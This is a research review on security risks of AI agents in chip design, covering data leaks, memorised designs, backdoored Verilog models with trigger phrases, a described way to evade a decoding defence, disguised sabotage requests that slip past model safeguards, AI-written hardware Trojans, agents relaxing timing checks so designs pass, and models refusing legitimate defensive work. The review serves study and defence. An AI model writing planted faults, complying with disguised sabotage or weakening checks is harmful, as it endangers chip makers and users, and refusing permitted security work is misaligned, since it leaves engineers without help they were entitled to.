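The best-known case predates design agents. In early 2023, employees in Samsung's semiconductor business put confidential material into ChatGPT three times within 20 days of the company lifting a ban on the chatbot, according to Fox Business' *Samsung employees reportedly leaked sensitive info on ChatGPT by accident*. CIO Dive, citing The Economist Korea, reports that one employee asked for help with faulty source code for a program that downloads measurement data, another asked it to optimise code for identifying defective equipment, and the third entered a transcript of a company meeting to get minutes.

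Samsung first limited each ChatGPT prompt to 1,024 bytes. In May it banned ChatGPT and other AI tools, calling the ban temporary in a memo it shared with Fortune (2023). The division that includes the chip business, however, restricted the tools heavily but did not ban them outright, according to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*.

By 2026 Samsung had changed course, and its chip design division, System LSI, was using Claude Code, according to *Samsung's chip division is using Claude AI to speed up development* (Shaik, 2026), which cites an article in Chosun Biz. InternetUA's *Samsung почала використовувати Claude Code для розробки чипів* (2026) reports that employees got access in May, first for selected tasks and later for chip design and verification.

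An agent chooses which files to open, and whatever it reads goes to the model. In the 2023 Samsung leaks, employees pasted confidential text into ChatGPT themselves, and the company responded by limiting prompts to 1,024 bytes. That limit would make an agent useless, since 1,024 bytes is about 25 lines of Verilog. With a cloud model, an engineer who asks an agent why a test fails may send the provider several modules, a log and part of a licensed block without seeing a list of them. What happens to that data depends on the contract, especially on how long the provider may keep the data and whether it may use the data for training.

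A limited search of news coverage found no confirmed leak through a chip design agent since the Samsung incidents. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a company that discovers a leak has good reasons not to disclose it, and a company whose provider stored too much of its data might never find out.

One remedy is to filter what the provider receives. *SABLE* (Li and Kim, 2026) describes a system that lets a cloud model tune analog circuits in Cadence's software without seeing the factory's data. The paper assumes that the provider may store, study or train on everything it receives, but does not break into the customer's machines. A local program gives the model an anonymised summary of the circuit. The model proposes new component values, and the local program checks them, runs the simulation and returns selected numbers. The model can call only 28 approved functions and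 read only 20 approved quantities for each transistor. A separate filter removes file paths and factory names from any free text.

Li and Kim tried to extract protected data with eight fixed probes, two readings of real circuits and ten sessions in which another model adapted its attack over eight turns, and they found no leaks. Ten sessions are too few to rule out an occasional leak, because if one session in ten leaked on average, ten sessions would still show no leak about a third of the time. The test also looked for leaks partly with the same patterns that the filter uses, so both could miss a name that fits no pattern.

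The filtered data was still useful. With one run per model, seven of 11 models met the specification for an oscillator and four met the specification for a harder amplifier task. But Li and Kim acknowledge that a provider could combine many readings to estimate the factory's transistor parameters, or recognise a circuit from its anonymised connections. They recommend running the model on the company's own machines where these risks matter.

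The method also suits analog tuning unusually well because the model needs only numbers. But an agent that writes or debugs RTL code has to read the code, so filtering out passwords, user names and server addresses still leaves the design visible to the model.

### Data kept in memory and logs

Agents store data to avoid repeating work. Zang and colleagues describe design agents that retrieve design rules and past error logs to guide their next steps. An error log from an unreleased chip can reveal almost as much as a bug list. The transcript of a long session may contain every file the agent opened and any password a script printed.

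AI agents' transcripts and notes can contain copies of confidential design files. These copies are often stored outside the design repository, where the original file permissions don't apply. If a company removes an engineer's access to a licensed block, the engineer may still find its code in an old transcript. Deleting the main copy when a licence expires also leaves any code that the agent copied into its notes. A company can delete transcripts and notes sooner, but it then loses the transcripts that an investigator would need after an attack.

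Li and Kim's system filters a model's earlier reasoning before feeding it back into a prompt, which keeps protected names in old text out of new requests. The system cannot erase what the provider has already stored. Concern about memory and logs is based on how agents work, not on a documented leak from a chip company.

### Data carried between projects or customers

In Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Show Promise In Secure IC Design*, the hardware security researcher Rahul Kande warns that an attacker could probably extract information from a model that constantly learns from its prompts and answers. Vendors present learning from past work as an advantage. In the same article, Mike Borza of Synopsys describes a product that captures a customer's "local knowledge" by continuing to learn.

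An agent that keeps its memory between projects can leak one customer's design to another. Suppose a design-services company builds network chips for two competitors. On the first project, its agent solves a timing problem by arranging a packet buffer in an unusual way, and saves the solution and code to its memory. Six months later, it encounters a similar problem on the second project, retrieves the code and adapts it. The second customer's chip then contains part of the first customer's design. Human engineers also carry experience between jobs, and contracts generally accept that they can't forget it. But an agent can reproduce large amounts of code exactly, and the second team may not know where it came from.

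The obvious fix is to give each project its own memory with matching access rights, but this loses some of the benefit of persistent memory. In a cloud service, customers must also rely on the vendor's assurance that it keeps their data separate, as with Design Conductor.

### Designs memorised in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Chip companies have a strong reason to fine-tune models on their own Verilog, because public Verilog is scarce and lower in quality. NVIDIA, for example, used its proprietary designs to train ChipNeMo, a model for its own engineers.

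*VeriLeaky* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a private design collection a Verilog-writing model reveals after being trained on it. In the scenario studied, a design house sells access to the model. The researchers trained Llama 3.1-8B on the public RTLCoder dataset and 703 of their own modules. Several of these modules had been through tape-out, and about a third were cryptographic accelerators. The researchers tested 27 combinations of the number of passes over the data, the learning rate and the randomness of the output.

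To test for leakage, the team prompted each model with the instructions used in training, which gave a module's name, its ports and a general description. This is a deliberately bad case, since an outsider would rarely know the exact wording. They then compared the output with the original in two ways:

- **Code similarity.** Dolos, a plagiarism detector for program code, compared the structure of the two files. An output counted as leaked if it scored at least 60%.
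- **Formal equivalence.** Synopsys's Formality checked the ports and registers of the two designs one by one and reported what share behaved identically, however different the code looked.

In VeriLeaky, the worst combination leaked about 38% of modules, as measured by code similarity. In formal equivalence checks, an average of 18% to 47% of points matched, depending on the combination. A module can match at many points and still not work, so the 47% doesn't mean that the model reproduced almost half the designs. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026), a review that shares authors with VeriLeaky, says that fine-tuned models can "flawlessly regenerate" industrial-grade accelerators. VeriLeaky's results are more modest, and Wang and colleagues mention functional mismatches.

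The model that wrote the best Verilog also leaked the most, as measured by code similarity. It was 11 percentage points more likely than a model trained only on RTLCoder to produce at least one acceptable design in ten attempts. A company therefore can't expect better training settings alone to prevent the leak while keeping the benefit of its private code.

### Logic locking as a defence

Logic locking adds a secret key input to a circuit so that it works correctly only with the right key. Designers developed it to protect chips from dishonest factories. Wang and colleagues applied it to their training data with a tool called ASSURE, which can replace constants with values taken from the key, combine a branch condition with a key bit so that a wrong bit reverses the choice, and add a dummy operation beside a real one so that the key selects between them. The model is therefore trained on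 code that leaves out part of the design's meaning.

For two sets of training settings, locking reduced formal equivalence by just under 10 points on average, with individual strategies ranging from 3 to 14 points. The share of modules that counted as leaked based on code similarity fell by less, about 7 points in one set and 2 in the other. Locking more of the code didn't reliably help, partly because some models left out the lock when they wrote the design. The locking tool also failed on between a fifth and a quarter of the modules, which went into the training data unprotected.

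The researchers also tested whether hints about the lock made the leak worse, by adding the name of the key's input port to the prompt, then the key's length or correct value. Naming the port had a strong effect on formal equivalence for the best model, while the other hints had less consistent effects. Measured by code similarity, the leaked share rose from 30% to 38% when the prompt named the port under one strategy, but fell from 32% to 22% when it gave the name and length under another. The review by Knechtel and colleagues describes these hints broadly as "interface declarations", but every prompt in the leakage test already listed the module's ordinary ports.

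Locking lowered the pass rates of the best model's code by almost 11 points on average, about as much as training on the private designs had raised them. A company in that position might as well leave its designs out of the training data, which would protect them completely and give about the same pass rates.

VeriLeaky also gives no score for a model that never saw the private designs. Such a model would still produce some similar code, because the prompts list the ports and, as Wang and colleagues note, most of their modules partly follow published work. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that reproducing training text is evidence of memorisation only in comparison with similar text the model never saw. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 38% is a leak.

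### Can a model forget a design?

*SALAD* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, provides part of the missing comparison. It tested machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The simplest version adjusts the model to predict the unwanted designs badly while still predicting the rest well. The team again used Llama 3.1-8B and 703 in-house designs, and measured recall, the share of a design's text that reappears in the output in the right order.

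The model trained on the private designs scored 45.1% for similarity to them, but a model that had never seen them scored 37.9%, so the training added only about seven points. The average probability that the model gave to each piece of the designs' text rose more, from 51% to 68%. The model therefore memorised something, but most of the similarity in its output would have been there without this training.

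Unlearning should reduce a model's recall of in-house designs only to the level of a clean model, which never saw them. Several methods went far below that level, and one, called gradient difference, cut recall to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues rate gradient difference the best protection for in-house designs, but a model that scores so far below a clean one has probably lost some general ability to write similar circuits. When they used the same method to remove benchmark problems instead, the model's success rate on a different benchmark fell to 14%, compared with 38% for a clean model. They did not publish pass rates for the models that had unlearned the in-house designs, so it is unknown how much ability those models lost.

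A gentler method, negative preference optimisation, brought recall to 36.2% after one pass, close to the clean model's recall. Another method, SimNPO, looked good at first, but a second measure showed signs of the private designs returning by the third pass. The SALAD paper advises caution with SimNPO for in-house designs, although the review by Knechtel and colleagues singles it out as able to "surgically scrub" them.

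*CircuitGuard* (Mashnoor, Akyash et al., 2025) leaves the trained model unchanged and weakens the internal signals most associated with memorised designs each time the model writes code. Functional correctness fell from 42% to 36%, still above the model's 24% before fine-tuning. The researchers labelled open-source files as "proprietary" for this test, so the original model may already have seen some of them.

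All three studies used a small model from 2024, so their percentages may not apply to the larger models behind commercial agents. Frontier models do still memorise training data, however. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI withdrew a well-known coding benchmark after finding that frontier models reproduced its solutions almost word for word. Attackers also may not need the training prompts. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports verbatim extraction rates of up to 22% from the older Llama 2 70B without knowledge of its training data.

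Unlearning also requires access to the model's weights and a list of what to remove. A chip company whose code ended up in a provider's training data does not have access to the weights and probably does not have such a list.

### Which deployment closes which route

Companies can use a shared cloud service, a cloud installation reserved for one customer, or a model on their own machines.

| Route | Shared cloud | Single-customer cloud | On-premises |
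|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent to a provider | Open, limited by contract and filtering | Narrower, but an outside company still hosts the data | Closed, if no part of the system calls an outside service |
| Memory and logs | Open at the provider and the chip company | Open, with copies in one customer's installation | Open inside the company |
| Between customers | Depends on the vendor's separation | Closed, if the vendor shares no memory or training | Closed, unless the company itself serves several customers |
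| Between projects | Open unless each has its own memory | The same | The same |
| Memorised in fine-tuning | Open to other customers if they share the trained model | Open to everyone the customer lets use the model | The same |

Running the model in-house protects designs from the model provider and its other customers, but does little to prevent leaks inside the company. A model trained on every project can reproduce a restricted design for an engineer who isn't authorized to see it. File permissions don't prevent this because the engineer never opens the file. Similarly, training on its own machines would not protect the hypothetical design house in VeriLeaky if it then sold access to the model, because customers could get the model to reproduce its designs.

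Alexander Petr of Keysight, which makes EDA software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some customers accept the cloud as the industry standard while others want machines with no internet connection. He described on-premises use as Keysight's objective, but that doesn't show how well any product isolates data. Kande expected companies to train models on their own servers when proprietary designs were involved. By contrast, Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*, reports that Samsung's consumer devices division gave employees access to all three outside services in June because the company no longer wanted to rely only on in-house AI.

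Li and Kim's results suggest that cloud models may be only slightly better than local ones for some tasks, although better quality is the usual argument for using them. Two of the four models that passed their amplifier test came from DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish the weights of many of their models, while Claude Opus 4.8 failed. Each model was run only once, so this evidence is weak. Still, before a company sends its process data to an outside provider for the sake of quality, it should check that a local model does worse on its own circuits.

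## Can a poisoned model or a malicious user plant hidden faults through an agent?

A chip company that runs a downloadable model on its own machines keeps its designs away from outside providers, but it has to trust whoever trained the model. If someone tampered with the training, an honest engineer who asks for an ordinary circuit can get a sabotaged one. A dishonest engineer can also use a sound model to weaken a chip. Neither attack needs a hidden instruction in the files that the agent reads.

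### How poisoned training data creates a trigger

A backdoored model is trained to behave normally unless a chosen trigger appears in its input. Developers usually make a Verilog-writing model by fine-tuning a general model on thousands of plain-English requests, each paired with the code that answers it. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds some pairs in which the request contains a trigger word or phrase and the code contains a malicious change. The model stores the association between the two in its numerical weights, along with everything else it learns, so it contains no separate piece of malicious code for a scanner to find.

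The attacker does not need access to the training itself. In *RTL-Breaker*, Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) assume only that the attacker controls some of the training data, for example by owning a public code repository that the developer copies from. The wording that triggers the backdoor has to be common enough that the victim will type it, but rare enough that it doesn't activate the backdoor during ordinary use, when someone may notice.

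"Trigger" has two meanings in this research. In a backdoored model, it is text in a request that activates the backdoor while the engineer is designing the chip. In a hardware Trojan, it is a condition inside the finished circuit that activates the Trojan once the chip is in use. An attacker could combine the two, so that certain wording makes the model write a Trojan that stays dormant in the chip until its own trigger condition occurs.

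### RTL-Breaker's slow adder

Mankali and colleagues say they were the first to study such an attack on a model that writes hardware code. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small downloadable model from Meta, on Verilog from public sources. For each kind of circuit they attacked, they poisoned 4% or 5% of the training samples. They used GPT-3.5 to write many variations of the clean and poisoned samples so that the model would learn the trigger rather than one particular text. They ran five case studies of ten designs each.

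In one of them, the user asks for a circuit that adds two 4-bit numbers. Without the trigger, the model wrote a carry look-ahead adder, which uses extra gates to compute all the carries at nearly the same time. With the trigger, it wrote a ripple-carry adder, which works one digit at a time, like addition on paper, because each digit depends on the carry from the one before. The difference in speed is tiny at four bits, but a ripple-carry adder's delay grows in proportion to the width of the numbers, and processors commonly add 64 bits at a time.

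The two adders always give the same answer, so no functional test can tell them apart, and formal equivalence checking would prove them equivalent. Timing analysis could expose the slow adder, but only if that adder limits the chip's speed. Even then, an engineer would probably attribute the slowness to mediocre code, since unpoisoned models also write slow circuits, as Design Conductor sometimes did. The attack is therefore better suited to degrading a competitor's product than to stealing secrets from it.

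In the other case studies, the backdoored model wrote circuits that gave wrong results, including a buffer that silently lost a piece of data and an arbiter (a circuit that decides which component may use a shared resource) that sometimes chose unfairly. These faults are much easier to find. Each appeared only for a particular input value, but the values were only four or eight bits wide where the paper gives a width. Random testing would normally hit an 8-bit value within a few hundred attempts. Mankali and colleagues accept that ordinary verification may catch such faults, and suggest that a serious attacker would use a hardware Trojan triggered by a much rarer condition.

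They also ran backdoored models on VerilogEval, a standard benchmark for Verilog-writing models. The two reported scores were 95% and 97% of a clean model's. The benchmark's requests do not contain the trigger, so a company that chooses a model by its benchmark scores would have no reason to suspect these. But the scores do not measure how reliably the backdoor works when the trigger does appear. Mankali and colleagues say that the model produced the malicious code "systematically and reliably", but they do not give a rate.

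### Semantic consensus decoding

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) supply the missing success rate and propose a defence in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*. They poisoned 5% of the training data of three 7-billion-parameter models, using RTL-Breaker's kind of trigger and two older kinds. With no defence, the RTL-Breaker trigger worked on 82% to 98% of requests, depending on the model and benchmark. The payload was an extra register that copies the circuit's input and changes nothing else, so the design still passes every functional test. The register does no harm unless an attacker can also read it from outside, for instance by measuring the chip's power consumption.

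The defence relies on a guess about where attackers put triggers. A request for a circuit contains functional requirements, such as the width of a counter or the kind of reset, and wording about style or quality that doesn't change what the circuit does. Yang and colleagues argue that attackers strongly prefer to hide triggers in the wording about style or quality. A trigger made from functional requirements would have to be a combination unusual enough not to go off by accident, and the victim might never request that combination.

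A small extra model with 0.6 billion parameters first reduces the request to its functional requirements. The main model then writes the code one token at a time, but scores each possible next token twice, once after reading the full request and once after reading the reduced one. Semantic consensus decoding combines the two sets of scores as follows:

final score = reduced score + w × (full score − reduced score), where w = e^(−βD)

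D is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of scores over the whole vocabulary, and β sets the strength of the defence. If the extra wording makes no difference, D is zero, w is 1 and the model behaves as usual. At the default β of 1.5, a D of 2 makes w about 0.05, so the extra wording has almost no effect, and the defence doesn't need to identify the trigger.

The defence cut the average success rate of the three attacks from 89% to 2.2% on VerilogEval. On ResBench, a set of 56 harder problems, the rate fell from 93% to either 1.4% or 2.6%; the paper gives both figures for the same setting. The models' ordinary code did not get worse. The share of problems they solved at the first attempt stayed level or rose slightly, except for CodeLlama on VerilogEval, where it rose from 35% to 44%. A simpler defence, which asks GPT-5 to rewrite the request in safer words, still let through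 about half of the RTL-Breaker attacks on VerilogEval. GPT-5 often replaced the trigger with a synonym that also activated the backdoor.

Those results depend on the trigger being in the wording that the small model removes. In three of RTL-Breaker's five case studies, the trigger was a module name, a signal name or an ordinary Verilog construct. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't change the module's header, and they tested only triggers in the wording of the request. A trigger in the header would appear in both versions of a request, so the two sets of scores would agree and the defence would have no effect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that triggers disguised as functional requirements could survive, and they describe their method as a first line of defence to use with testbenches, formal verification and Trojan detection.

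They also give a proof that an attacker can't beat the defence by training a stronger backdoor, because a stronger push towards malicious code also makes D larger. But the proof assumes that D is about as large as the push, which can fail because D is an average over the whole vocabulary. If a trigger raised the score of one token by 10 in a vocabulary of 32,000 and left the others unchanged, D would be only about 0.06, and more than 90% of the push would get through. The backdoors in the experiments evidently shifted many scores at once, but an attacker who knew about the defence could try to train one that shifts only a few.

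The company also has to be able to change how the model picks its tokens, which is easy with a downloadable model but which commercial providers do not normally allow. The method suits a short request better than an agent's working context, which may hold hundreds of pages of code, logs and documentation in which function and style are hard to separate.

### Small fine-tuned models and large commercial ones

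Poisoning is quite plausible for a small specialised model. *RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026) explains why a design house might use one from a source it can't check. Secrecy rules, cost and response time can make cloud models unattractive, and clean training data for hardware is hard to collect. The company may therefore download a compact model that someone else has fine-tuned, without a complete record of how they did it. Whoever publishes such a model controls the entire training process, so they don't need to get poisoned data into someone else's training set.

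Poisoning a model through its training data alone can take few samples. Yang and colleagues trained on about 12,000 pairs and by default poisoned 5% of them, or about 600. When they poisoned only 1%, or about 120 pairs, the backdoors in one of the models still worked 46% of the time. At 10%, they worked 97% of the time.

The experiments suggest that greater capacity does not make a model safer. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the attack's average success rate rose from 79% for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 94% for the one with 14 billion. Much larger models can also have backdoors if someone controls their training. The trading firm Jane Street deliberately trained hidden triggers into three models for a public challenge unrelated to chip design. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that each was a version of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters.

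Training a model on more clean data may protect it from poisoning less than expected. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could give models of up to 13 billion parameters a backdoor, regardless of how much clean text they were also trained on. That backdoor only made the models print gibberish, which is much simpler than writing a working circuit with a subtle flaw.

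An outsider would still face several obstacles to poisoning a large commercial model that these experiments left out. The planted code has to get through the provider's filtering, and its effect has to survive months of later training on other tasks. The attacker cannot inspect the result before release, and every customer would receive the same backdoor, so any of them might discover it. None of the chip design studies tested a model of this kind, so the risk to commercial models is inferred. A dishonest employee at the provider could poison the model much more easily than an outsider. Commercial models that a vendor has specialised for chip design, such as those in Cadence's Maestro, are intermediate in difficulty, because the hardware data they learn from is scarcer and each planted sample has more influence.

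A company that already has a suspect model can try to clean it. Rezakhani and colleagues propose fine-tuning a small model on trusted Verilog, then training the suspect model on the same code and rewarding it for matching the small model's output and internal signals. In their main test, this cut the share of trigger requests that produced a Trojan from 91% to 16%, and a different fine-tuning technique lowered it to 9%. Simply training the suspect model on the trusted code lowered it only to 30%. Knechtel and colleagues say the unlearning methods tested in SALAD could in principle remove backdoors as well.

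These figures come from an unusually crude attack. Rezakhani and colleagues put Trojans into 80% of the poisoning dataset, which damaged the models so badly that an ordinary benchmark would have revealed a problem. One model's score on VerilogEval fell from 57% to 29%. A subtler backdoor might be easier or harder to remove. In practice, the company does not know the trigger, so it cannot measure whether the cleaning worked. A company should not trust an important design to a model that might still write a Trojan in one case out of six. Starting again from a model with a known history may be simpler.

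All of these poisoning experiments gave a model one request and examined the code it wrote. An agent would also simulate the code and read the timing report, and it might replace a slow adder without detecting the poisoning that caused it. But an agent also breaks an engineer's request into many smaller ones in its own words, which might include the trigger. It is unknown whether these effects make an agent more or less vulnerable overall.

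### What models will do for a malicious user

The other threat is a malicious user who uses an unpoisoned model to plant faults in a chip. Commercial models are trained to refuse many harmful requests, but hardware sabotage is hard to recognise. Engineers testing a chip's defences use much the same vocabulary as engineers trying to defeat them, and a malicious change can look like a routine improvement to power use or speed.

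*HarmChip*, from April 2026, is a benchmark of such requests. It covers 120 threats in 16 areas of hardware security, ranging from side channels, which leak secrets through power use or timing, to supply-chain attacks. A language model turned attacks from research papers on each threat into 360 "easy" and 360 "hard" requests disguised as normal engineering. Sixteen models were tested on these requests, and one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, also judged whether each answer gave substantive help or amounted to a refusal.

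On the hard requests, the four most resistant models helped less than 10% of the time, while Mistral's Devstral helped every time. Step-3.5-Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped least often on both sets, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick complied with almost every request. Phrasing made a large difference for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 12.5% of the hard requests but 44% of the easy ones, which were more direct. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, helped with the hard requests more often than Sonnet did. Knechtel and colleagues write in their review that safety-hardened models show "near-zero resistance" to disguised attacks, but HarmChip's own figures show that this is not true of the most resistant models.

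HarmChip reports that models refuse legitimate security work, such as a defensive test that mentions Trojans by name, yet accept harmful requests in innocent language. It calls this main finding an "alignment paradox". The evidence that models accept harmful requests is much stronger, because HarmChip's success rate counts only how often models comply with malicious requests, not how often they refuse honest engineers. *CITADEL* (2026), a study of AI-made Trojans by Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, offers some independent support for the claim about legitimate work, reporting that some models blocked its benign research entirely. A refusal also doesn't always show that a model recognised an attack. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the attack and explained its refusal, while Step-3.5-Flash returned an empty response.

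There are other reasons to be cautious about the scores. "Compliance" means that the judge found useful content in the answer, not that anyone built a working attack from it. The selection of requests is also puzzling. According to the paper, a request counted as hard if the three most resistant of six trial models had complied with it, but those six included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which later refused nearly all the hard requests. The tests also ran every model through a general-purpose service with default settings, so a commercial design agent with its own filters and standing instructions could behave differently.

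Differences between models matter a great deal to a company choosing an agent for its staff. They matter less when an attacker can choose freely, because the attacker will use the most compliant model. Devstral and Llama 4 Maverick are both downloadable, and a provider cannot monitor or block someone who runs them on a private computer.

### Trojans made with AI help

Producing a working Trojan with a model is much harder than getting a helpful answer from one, but several groups have done it. In *Harnessing the Power of General-Purpose LLMs in Hardware Trojan Design*, Kokolakis, Moschos and Keromytis (2024) used a general-purpose model to find suitable places for malicious changes in a modern RISC-V processor and to write those changes. They tested the modified design on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to behave like another circuit, and showed that the changes could corrupt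 the processor's results and stop it from working.

The AI Hardware Attack Challenge tested whether people with less training could do the same. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, ran it over two years as part of CSAW, an annual student cybersecurity event. Participants used generative AI to add exploitable flaws to open-source designs, including RISC-V processors and encryption circuits, and had to demonstrate a working attack. The 2025 edition included Trojans in an encryption core at three levels of difficulty, according to CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge 2025* (2025).

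According to the research news on NYU Tandon's *Hammond Pearce* page, two entries came from undergraduates who knew very little about chip design or security, and both contained flaws that standard scoring systems rated as medium to high severity. Flaws across all the entries included ones that gave unauthorised access to memory, leaked encryption keys or crashed the system. The most effective teams built automated tools that analysed the code, chose a location and inserted a Trojan with little or no human help. Participants found the models' safeguards fairly easy to bypass.

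Press coverage overstated the results. Brooklyn Eagle's *Brooklyn researchers warn AI can be weaponized to plant flaws* (2025) called the Trojans "undetectable", while NYU Tandon described them as hard to detect. The contest had no comparison group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much the models contributed to the novices' success. The designs were public, and no colleague reviewed the changes. Jason Blocklove, who led the study, told NYU Tandon that the researchers were addressing problems that "don't exist in the real world yet".

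IEEE HOST, a hardware security symposium, held another such contest in May 2026. Each team's AI system had to create all the Trojans, and people could paste them into the design but not edit them.

In October 2026, Thangellamudi and colleagues made AI insertion of Trojans systematic with a tool called CITADEL. It gives GPT-5 a map of how data flows through a design and a public catalogue of known hardware weaknesses, and GPT-5 ranks the weaknesses that could apply. A person then chooses a weakness and a signal to attack and supplies the module's code, and GPT-5 writes the altered version. The tool's stated purpose is to produce realistic examples for testing Trojan detectors, because researchers have relied on a small set of handmade ones.

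The tool produced 15 Trojans in five designs, including an encryption core, a small processor and a memory controller. All 15 compiled, synthesized into gates and worked when the researchers deliberately activated them. None interfered with the design's normal behaviour during 100,000 random inputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 did worse with the same instructions, often producing unstable logic or Trojans that activated too easily.

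CITADEL shows that a 2025 model could write a Trojan that fits an existing design. The evidence that its Trojans are hard to find is weaker. A Trojan that stays hidden through 100,000 random inputs could still have a trigger that occurs about once in 33,000, and a commercial verification team can run far more tests than that. Thangellamudi and colleagues say that their Trojans "consistently evade existing detection methods", but they publish no test against a detector. Other researchers have run such tests on AI-made Trojans, notably in TrojanGYM.

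### How current are the tested models?

| Study | Models tested | Newest model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Mankali and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 2024 |
| Yang and colleagues | CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, up to 14 billion parameters | 2024 |
| Rezakhani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama and CodeV-R1, up to 14 billion parameters | 2025 |
| *HarmChip* | 16 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 |
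| Thangellamudi and colleagues | GPT-5, with remarks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | 2025 |

None of these studies covers the models that commercial agents use at the end of 2026. Newer models are better at writing hardware code and so presumably better at writing Trojans, but whether they will agree to do it is harder to predict. In one HarmChip test, which requested help with a side-channel attack, GPT-4.1 wrote a working script, while GPT-5.4 declined and suggested defensive work. But in the same benchmark, some models from early 2026 were far more compliant than others released at the same time, so a recent model will not necessarily refuse.

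### Does a capable insider need AI?

An experienced designer can sabotage a chip without a language model, because a Trojan in RTL code can be a few lines long and someone who knows the design will know where to put them. Thangellamudi and colleagues list six tools, including one from 2017, that insert Trojans or help people do so without a language model. The difficult parts are getting access to the design, which a model doesn't provide, and getting the change past colleagues and tests.

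This objection is persuasive for senior designers and for intelligence services, which can hire experts. It is weaker for people who have access but lack the skill. A large chip project gives many people permission to change files, including contractors, verification engineers and system administrators. An administrator with a grudge could always delete or leak files, but probably could not have written a flaw that makes the chip fail only under a rare condition. The undergraduates' results suggest this is no longer a safe assumption, at least for small, public designs.

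Even a skilled insider may save time by using an agent. Nobody knows every part of a modern chip, and an agent can read an unfamiliar block in minutes and explain how it works. Asking the company's agent about another team's code also attracts less attention than asking that team. If someone later finds the flaw, the insider can claim the agent made a mistake.

But an insider who plants a fault through the company's agent can leave more evidence than one who edits the code by hand. If the company keeps transcripts, they contain the request as well as the resulting change, and a request to weaken a chip is much better evidence of intent than a few odd lines of Verilog. A careful insider would therefore use a private model. That would mean either taking the code out of the company first or describing the circuit from memory, which would lose much of the agent's advantage. Deleting transcripts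 early to protect confidential designs would remove this deterrent.

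## What can agents get wrong when nobody attacks them?

Agents make serious mistakes even when nobody attacks them, so people may well believe an insider who plants a flaw and blames the agent. An agent can write a circuit that works but leaves out a protection that nobody told it to include. It can misdiagnose a problem or overrate its own design. It can also get a design past a required check by weakening the check, for example by relaxing a timing limit until the design meets it.

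### Working hardware with a protection missing

An agent could leave a chip's debug or test port unlocked simply because the specification never mentions a lock. In the hypothetical case of the licensed encryption block, a hidden instruction made the agent do the same thing. ITPro's *Mitre reveals ten worst hardware security weaknesses in 2021* quotes a warning from MITRE, a US non-profit, that a user may then be able to bypass the chip's other protections through the port. Poor access control on a debug or test port is listed as CWE-1191 in MITRE's *2025 Most Important Hardware Weaknesses* (2025). The number comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that engineers use to classify security flaws. MITRE maintains the catalogue and describes its entries as software and hardware weaknesses "that can become vulnerabilities".

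A missing check on a register is just as easy to overlook. Chen, Shuai and colleagues (2026), in *HardSecBench*, give the example of a settings register that software should be able to write once and then lock. The processor writes to the register over the main bus, but other parts of the chip can also reach it through direct memory access (DMA), which bypasses the processor. A simplified version looks like this:

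```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (!rst_n)                     cfg <= 8'h00;
  else if (bus_write && !locked)  cfg <= bus_data;
  else if (dma_write)             cfg <= dma_data;
```

Ordinary tests pass because both routes store the right value. But the last line doesn't check the lock, so anyone who controls a device with DMA access can change the settings later. Adding `&& !locked` to that line fixes the flaw.

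An agent may omit such a check because the requirement is in a document it never receives. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, found 283 protections across 28 circuit blocks in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project. All of them were recorded in separate configuration files that reviewers check at signoff. A human designer on the project would know about those files, but a model given only the functional description would have no information about them.

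Chen and colleagues measured how often models add protections that the request leaves out. Their benchmark has 924 tasks, about two-thirds in Verilog and the rest in C for firmware, and covers 76 CWE entries. Eighteen models received only the functional requirements and could repair their code for up to five rounds, with feedback on functional failures but none on security. By the end, the models met 93% to 98% of the functional requirements but only 37% to 46% of the security requirements.

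The repair rounds resemble a design agent's normal work, and they hardly improved security. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model on both measures, went from 94% to 98% on function and from 43% to 46% on security. A loop driven by functional tests gives the agent no reason to add a check that the tests don't cover. Language models wrote the benchmark's tasks and tests, though experts audited a sample of 100.

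Yang and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and GLM-5.2, on 98 circuits from real open-source chips, each in four hardware languages. The security tests cover five CWE families. One of them, CWE-226, concerns secrets left in memory that another task will reuse. Even a module that encrypts correctly passes only if it erases its key whenever a job finishes, fails or is aborted.

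Given only the functional description, the five models passed the functional tests 73% to 79% of the time and the security tests 14% to 35% of the time. MiniMax-M3 had the best functional score but passed only 20% of the security tests. Yang and colleagues then tried two other prompts, with these average results:

| What the model received | Passed functional tests | Passed security tests | Passed both |
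|---|---|---|---|
| Functional description only | 76% | 23% | 19% |
| The same, with an instruction to analyse security first | 63% | 54% | 46% |
| The same, with the relevant CWE entry | 60% | 59% | 50% |

A general reminder therefore achieves most of the improvement, but with some loss of function. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models mainly lack awareness, not the ability to write defensive code. That is only partly convincing, since the models still failed about 40% of the security tests when the prompt named the weakness. The loss of function is not inevitable. When the researchers had the models write a working draft first and then add specific missing protections, 62% of the designs passed both the functional and the security tests.

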